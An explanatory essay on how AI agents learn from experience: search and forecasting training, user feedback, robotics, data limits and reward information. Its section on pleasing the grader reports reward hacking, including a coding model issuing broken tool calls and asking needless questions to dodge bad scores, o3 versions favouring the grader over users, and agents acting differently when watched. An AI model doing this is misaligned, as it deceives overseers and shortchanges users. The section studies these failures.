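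The last row comes from *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026), which trained a newer model with live search tools. The model gained 8.7 points on xbench-DeepSearch but only 3.9 and 2.1 on two other tests. Much of this may have come from finishing more often, since the untrained model gave a valid answer in 87.6% of runs and the trained one in 99.9%. If the unfinished runs were no harder than the rest, finishing them would alone have raised the xbench-DeepSearch score from 51.1% to about 58%. This probably overstates the effect, because the unfinished runs were likely somewhat harder. Still, an agent that completes more runs isn't necessarily better at judging evidence.

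### Forecasts that have since resolved

Forecasting questions have answers that nobody could have written down in advance. Developers can use past events instead of waiting for new outcomes, as long as they restrict the agent to pages from before a cutoff date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to generate such questions in bulk from daily news.

A common measure is the Brier score:

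Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the real probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes is correct.

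Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained an agent on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. They also report that it beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256 to the agent's 0.254 (lower is better).

That victory means little, because every model in the comparison did worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by always saying 50%. The questions were hard, since the researchers had chosen ones on which the market was undecided, but the market's own prices still beat that baseline, scoring 0.189. Calibration also improved by 39% with search switched off, so the training probably did more to reduce the agent's overconfidence than to teach it to find good evidence.

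One run shows how weak the signal from a single outcome can be. The agent had to estimate the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. It searched for positions from the 2024 election campaign and wrote as though that election hadn't happened yet. It still earned an excellent score of 0.04, because it gave a probability of 20% and no meeting took place.

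The results from Ye and colleagues are better evidence that forecasters can learn to research. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved events, with forecasts on several dates for most of them. On 230 later events, it picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Its Brier score, which here sums the errors over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. By swapping evidence between the trained and untrained models, the researchers showed that the trained model both found better evidence and drew better probabilities from it.

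Ye and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual update. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can teach the model the wrong probabilities, because the spread of scores may depend on which outcome occurs. In effect, the model aims for:

target for an outcome ∝ real probability / spread of scores when it occurs

If the real probabilities are 70% and 30%, and the spreads are 0.2 and 0.1, dividing each probability by its spread gives weights of 3.5 and 3, so training pushes the model towards 54% and 46%. Leaving out the division fixes this. In the experiments, the flaw made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome it rated most likely was right, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the flaw.

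### Learning from users

People who use an agent often correct its work, and the corrections can serve as training data. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections from a Tencent Cloud tool that suggests code as programmers type. The raw logs had too many half-finished edits to train on, so the researchers marked the code on either side of each suggestion, waited until the programmer moved on, and took whatever was then between the marks as the right answer. Another model trimmed this to the part the programmer had needed at the time of the suggestion.

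Programmers accepted 35.7% of suggestions after training, up from 25.7%, and the acceptance rate was still rising as Dong and colleagues added data. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, because the trimming favoured suggestions that a person could check within seconds, and people may accept short suggestions more readily even if the tool is no better at programming.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has described a much faster cycle in which it turns users' reactions into scores and releases a new version of its Composer model every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small compared with Tencent's, but they come on top of earlier training.

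*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that in successful deployments, companies usually confine the learning to one well-measured component instead of letting a whole agent learn freely from the world. In Meta's advertising system, for example, reinforcement learning tunes the settings of an existing bidding program. The survey also warns that many papers described as "real-world" report only results from simulators or historical data.

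### More data for robots

For robots, the variety of the data matters more than the amount. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks such as pouring water. The robot's ability to work in a new place with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Once each environment or object had enough demonstrations, more of them added almost nothing. Robots trained on demonstrations that four people collected in one afternoon then succeeded about 90% of the time on two new tasks in unfamiliar settings.

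Robots can learn from their own attempts as well as from human demonstrations. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had practised jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso, with people stepping in to correct some mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work they completed per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. The robots could already partly do these tasks, so the figures don't show how quickly they would learn an unfamiliar one.

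### The "era of experience"

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents would come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that this data would eventually far exceed everything people have written.

Silver and Sutton's argument starts from the limits of human data. A model that imitates people can match much of what they do, but new theorems and inventions aren't yet in the text it learns from. An agent trained on human ratings also can't learn a better method if the raters don't recognise it as better. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, even an expert's rating of a cake recipe is grounded only if the expert has eaten the cake.

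Silver and Sutton also expect agents to learn continuously over months or years, act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and plan using their own predictions of what their actions will do. They point out that a model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and that people got past such ideas by testing them.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is strong evidence that agents can learn from their own data in mathematics, where software can easily score every attempt. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so for goals such as improving someone's health.

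One objection is that experience may only make existing skills more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt at a problem, but the original models solved more problems when both were given many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues responded by training a model for longer, and it solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. The OpenWebRL agent also outperformed its untrained version with up to four attempts per task, but that is too few to show whether it had gained new skills.

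AI-written proofs, such as those of VP ≠ VNP, show that models can now go well beyond what people have written. But the proofs don't show how much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning, because the models also learned from a great deal of human mathematics.

Human data also seems to be a necessary starting point for many agents. Yang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without the 412 example runs. On the hardest tasks, success rose by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 points when the model had first imitated the examples. Another model produced those examples, but it had learned from human text.

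### When human text runs out

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI have made the best-known estimate of how much text is left. In 2024 they put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly sooner if developers trained models on more text than is efficient for the models' size. In a 2022 version, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The date moved later largely because developers found they could use filtered web pages and reuse good text several times.

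Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If the estimate is right, the stock is only about eight times that size. This would limit one source of improvement but not stop progress, because developers can also improve the model's design, use private data or train on the results of actions.

Agents that read more web pages don't add to this stock. In LiteResearcher's training, the agent opened pages 27.4 million times. At about 10,000 tokens per page, that is roughly 274 billion tokens, but nearly all of that text already existed. The new information was whether a particular search worked, whether an answer was right and what happened after each action.

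### What ten times more data buys

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the value of additional text in 2022, in their work on a model called Chinchilla. They fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability that would remain with an ideal model and unlimited text. The last term is the part of the loss due to limited data. Ten times as much data multiplies this term by 10^−0.28, or 0.52, cutting it by about 48%. A second tenfold increase cuts the remainder by 48%, for a total reduction of 72% with a hundred times the data.

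The effect on the whole loss is much smaller. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its loss was about 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94. Ten times as much text would lower this by 4%, to 1.86. A small fall in loss can still noticeably improve ability, but each further step requires ten times as much data as the last.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a data exponent of about 0.37, which would make the cut from ten times as much data about 57%. With either exponent, the formula describes fresh, varied text. It doesn't predict what an agent would learn from ten times as many attempts at similar tasks, and it doesn't support the idea that experience must be more valuable than text.

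### How much a pass or fail teaches

A pass-or-fail score contains very little information, especially if the agent almost always gets the same result. The average information in a result, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of success. On average, a result provides at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely. At a 1% chance of success, it provides about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost certain and so provides little information.

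| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 50% | 1.00 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 81% |

The last column matters because the update compares attempts with one another. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. At a 1% success rate per attempt, this happens with 85% of questions.

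Text provides far more information by this measure. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, so a page of 1,000 tokens carries about 2,800 bits that the model couldn't predict. An agent with a 1% success rate would need around 35,000 attempts to get as many bits from its scores. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning in 2025 as "sucking supervision through a straw".

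Although the comparison is fair about the quantity of information, it is misleading about its value. Most of the unpredictable bits in a page encode word choices or details the model will never need, while a score directly shows whether a method worked. Yang and colleagues gave each attempt one of three possible scores, so the scores for 54,000 attempts contained at most about 11 kilobytes of information. That was enough to help raise their agent's success rate by 16 points. The model evidently already had most of the necessary skills and learned from the scores which ones to use.

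Developers can also get more information from each attempt. Qu and colleagues had the model try every question eight times before each stage of training and kept only those it answered correctly one to seven times. When progress levelled off at 64.7% on GAIA, they switched to harder questions, and the score rose to 68.3%. A programmer's corrected code also provides more information than a pass or fail, because it shows what the answer should have been. So Karpathy's objection applies most strongly to long tasks at which an agent rarely succeeds, such as running a company for a year.

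### Waiting for results

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time. A drug still has to go through trials, however quickly an agent designs it, and they suggest that such delays could naturally slow AI self-improvement. The table shows how many rounds of learning fit into a year if each round depends on the one before. The times in the first two rows are assumptions.

| Source of feedback | Time per round | Successive rounds in a year |
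|---|---|---|
| Program test or proof check | 10 seconds | 3.2 million |
| Web research task | 10 minutes | 53,000 |
| Protein recipes at Ginkgo | About 20 days | 18 |
| Questions on Polymarket | 7 to 90 days | 4 to 52 |
| Crop trial | One growing season | 1 or 2 |

Running many experiments at once helps only up to a point. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 could test thousands of mixtures at once but could revise its approach only five times. Training on past events avoids the wait to find out whether forecasts were right, but the agent can't try a different action to see what would have happened. A simulator allows that, but the agent may pick up the simulator's errors.

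Waiting for results from the physical world probably slows AI research least, because most of that work consists of writing code, training models and running tests on computers. The waiting time depends on how much computing power a company has, and a large training run can still take months. But an agent that improves training software doesn't need to wait for a clinical trial or a harvest. Such delays would slow the use of AI in medicine much more than they would slow improvements to the AI.

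### Repeated data and recycled text

A large amount of experience can contain little new information. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, for example, included few closed freeway lanes. Lin and colleagues found the same problem with repeated robot demonstrations. Qu and colleagues raised the GAIA score from 58.7% to 66.8% by adding more varied questions to a set of multi-step puzzles.

Agents also gather repeated claims, less obviously, when they collect text that other AI systems wrote. Suppose each generation of pages repeats the previous generation's claims and introduces errors into 3% of the correct ones. After ten generations, 26% of the claims are wrong. If each generation also corrects 30% of the existing errors, the share of wrong claims never rises above about 9%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much agents can limit the spread of errors by checking a page before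 repeating its claims.

The same problem can affect training. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of models on text from earlier ones. Rare information disappeared first, and the output eventually became nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that this collapse happens when AI text replaces the original data. In their experiments, models didn't collapse when they kept the human text and added AI text to it. That is closer to what developers do, so a sudden collapse is unlikely. But keeping the old text doesn't correct false claims about recent events.

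AI-written text can also cause problems when an agent trains on different pages from those it later searches. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trained on a collection of pages from 2022 and then searched the live web. Using a fixed collection makes experiments repeatable, but this one mostly predates the spread of AI-written pages. An agent trained on it could learn to trust claims that several pages agree on, and continue to do so on the live web, where such agreement is less reliable.

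### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour its designers didn't intend. When Yang and colleagues used an ordinary model as the judge, the agent's training scores rose while its real success rate fell well below that of agents with better judges. A judge of the same size worked about as well as GPT-4.1 after they trained it on 12,500 labelled runs. Training with real users doesn't prevent the problem, as the daily.dev summary reports that Cursor's model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken tool calls, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions.

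Designers can block some of these shortcuts. Nong and colleagues wanted their agent to keep searching, so they added a bonus for tool calls worth at most 15% of the answer's score. A "mostly correct" answer with 30 calls scores 0.78, while a fully correct answer scores at least 0.90, so the agent can't make up for a worse answer by searching more. However, it still gains from searches that don't change the answer.

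More worryingly, a model might learn the general strategy of working out what its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency, though it comes from a single run of one older model.

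*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework which predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour reward-seeking. The paper's explanation is that a trick that works in only one training environment gets little reinforcement when there are many, whereas seeking a high score works in all of them. This creates a dilemma for the "era of experience", because variety is also the best remedy for repetitive data.

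Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct a bad reward over time. The reward would combine measurements such as heart rate or exam results, and users' reactions would adjust how they are combined. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, objected in 2025 that a capable agent could increase its reward by manipulating the users. Silver and Sutton concede that their method offers no guarantee. It also depends on users noticing the problem, which is hard if the agent behaves well whenever someone is watching. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one and act differently.

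### Where agents should learn fastest

Agents should improve fastest at tasks where feedback is quick, easy to get, varied and hard to fake. Formal mathematics fits best, because software can reliably check a proof within seconds and an agent can generate new problems. Programming is a close second. Ding and colleagues point out that the clearest research successes of language models, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, pair a model with software that tests its proposals. They also place this kind of check near the top of their verification ladder.

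Agents should also get better quickly at operating websites and finding specific facts, as the gains from 2026 suggest. But the training questions mostly have short, stable answers, and a model that learns to find them may not get much better at weighing conflicting evidence. The drop in scores on LiveBrowseComp's recent facts is a reason to test each new agent on events that happened after its training.

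Laboratory work should advance more slowly, with the fastest progress where an instrument can measure the result automatically, such as the brightness of a protein sample. Robots should first become reliable in factories and warehouses, where they can practise the same job thousands of times and a camera can show whether a part is in the right place. Homes are harder because each one is different and a failed attempt can break something.

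Progress will probably be slowest in fields such as education and preventive medicine, where the result that matters may take years to appear and has many possible causes. An agent can learn within a day to write health advice that readers rate highly, but to find out whether the advice prevents heart attacks, researchers would have to follow thousands of people for years. By then the model that gave it would be out of date.
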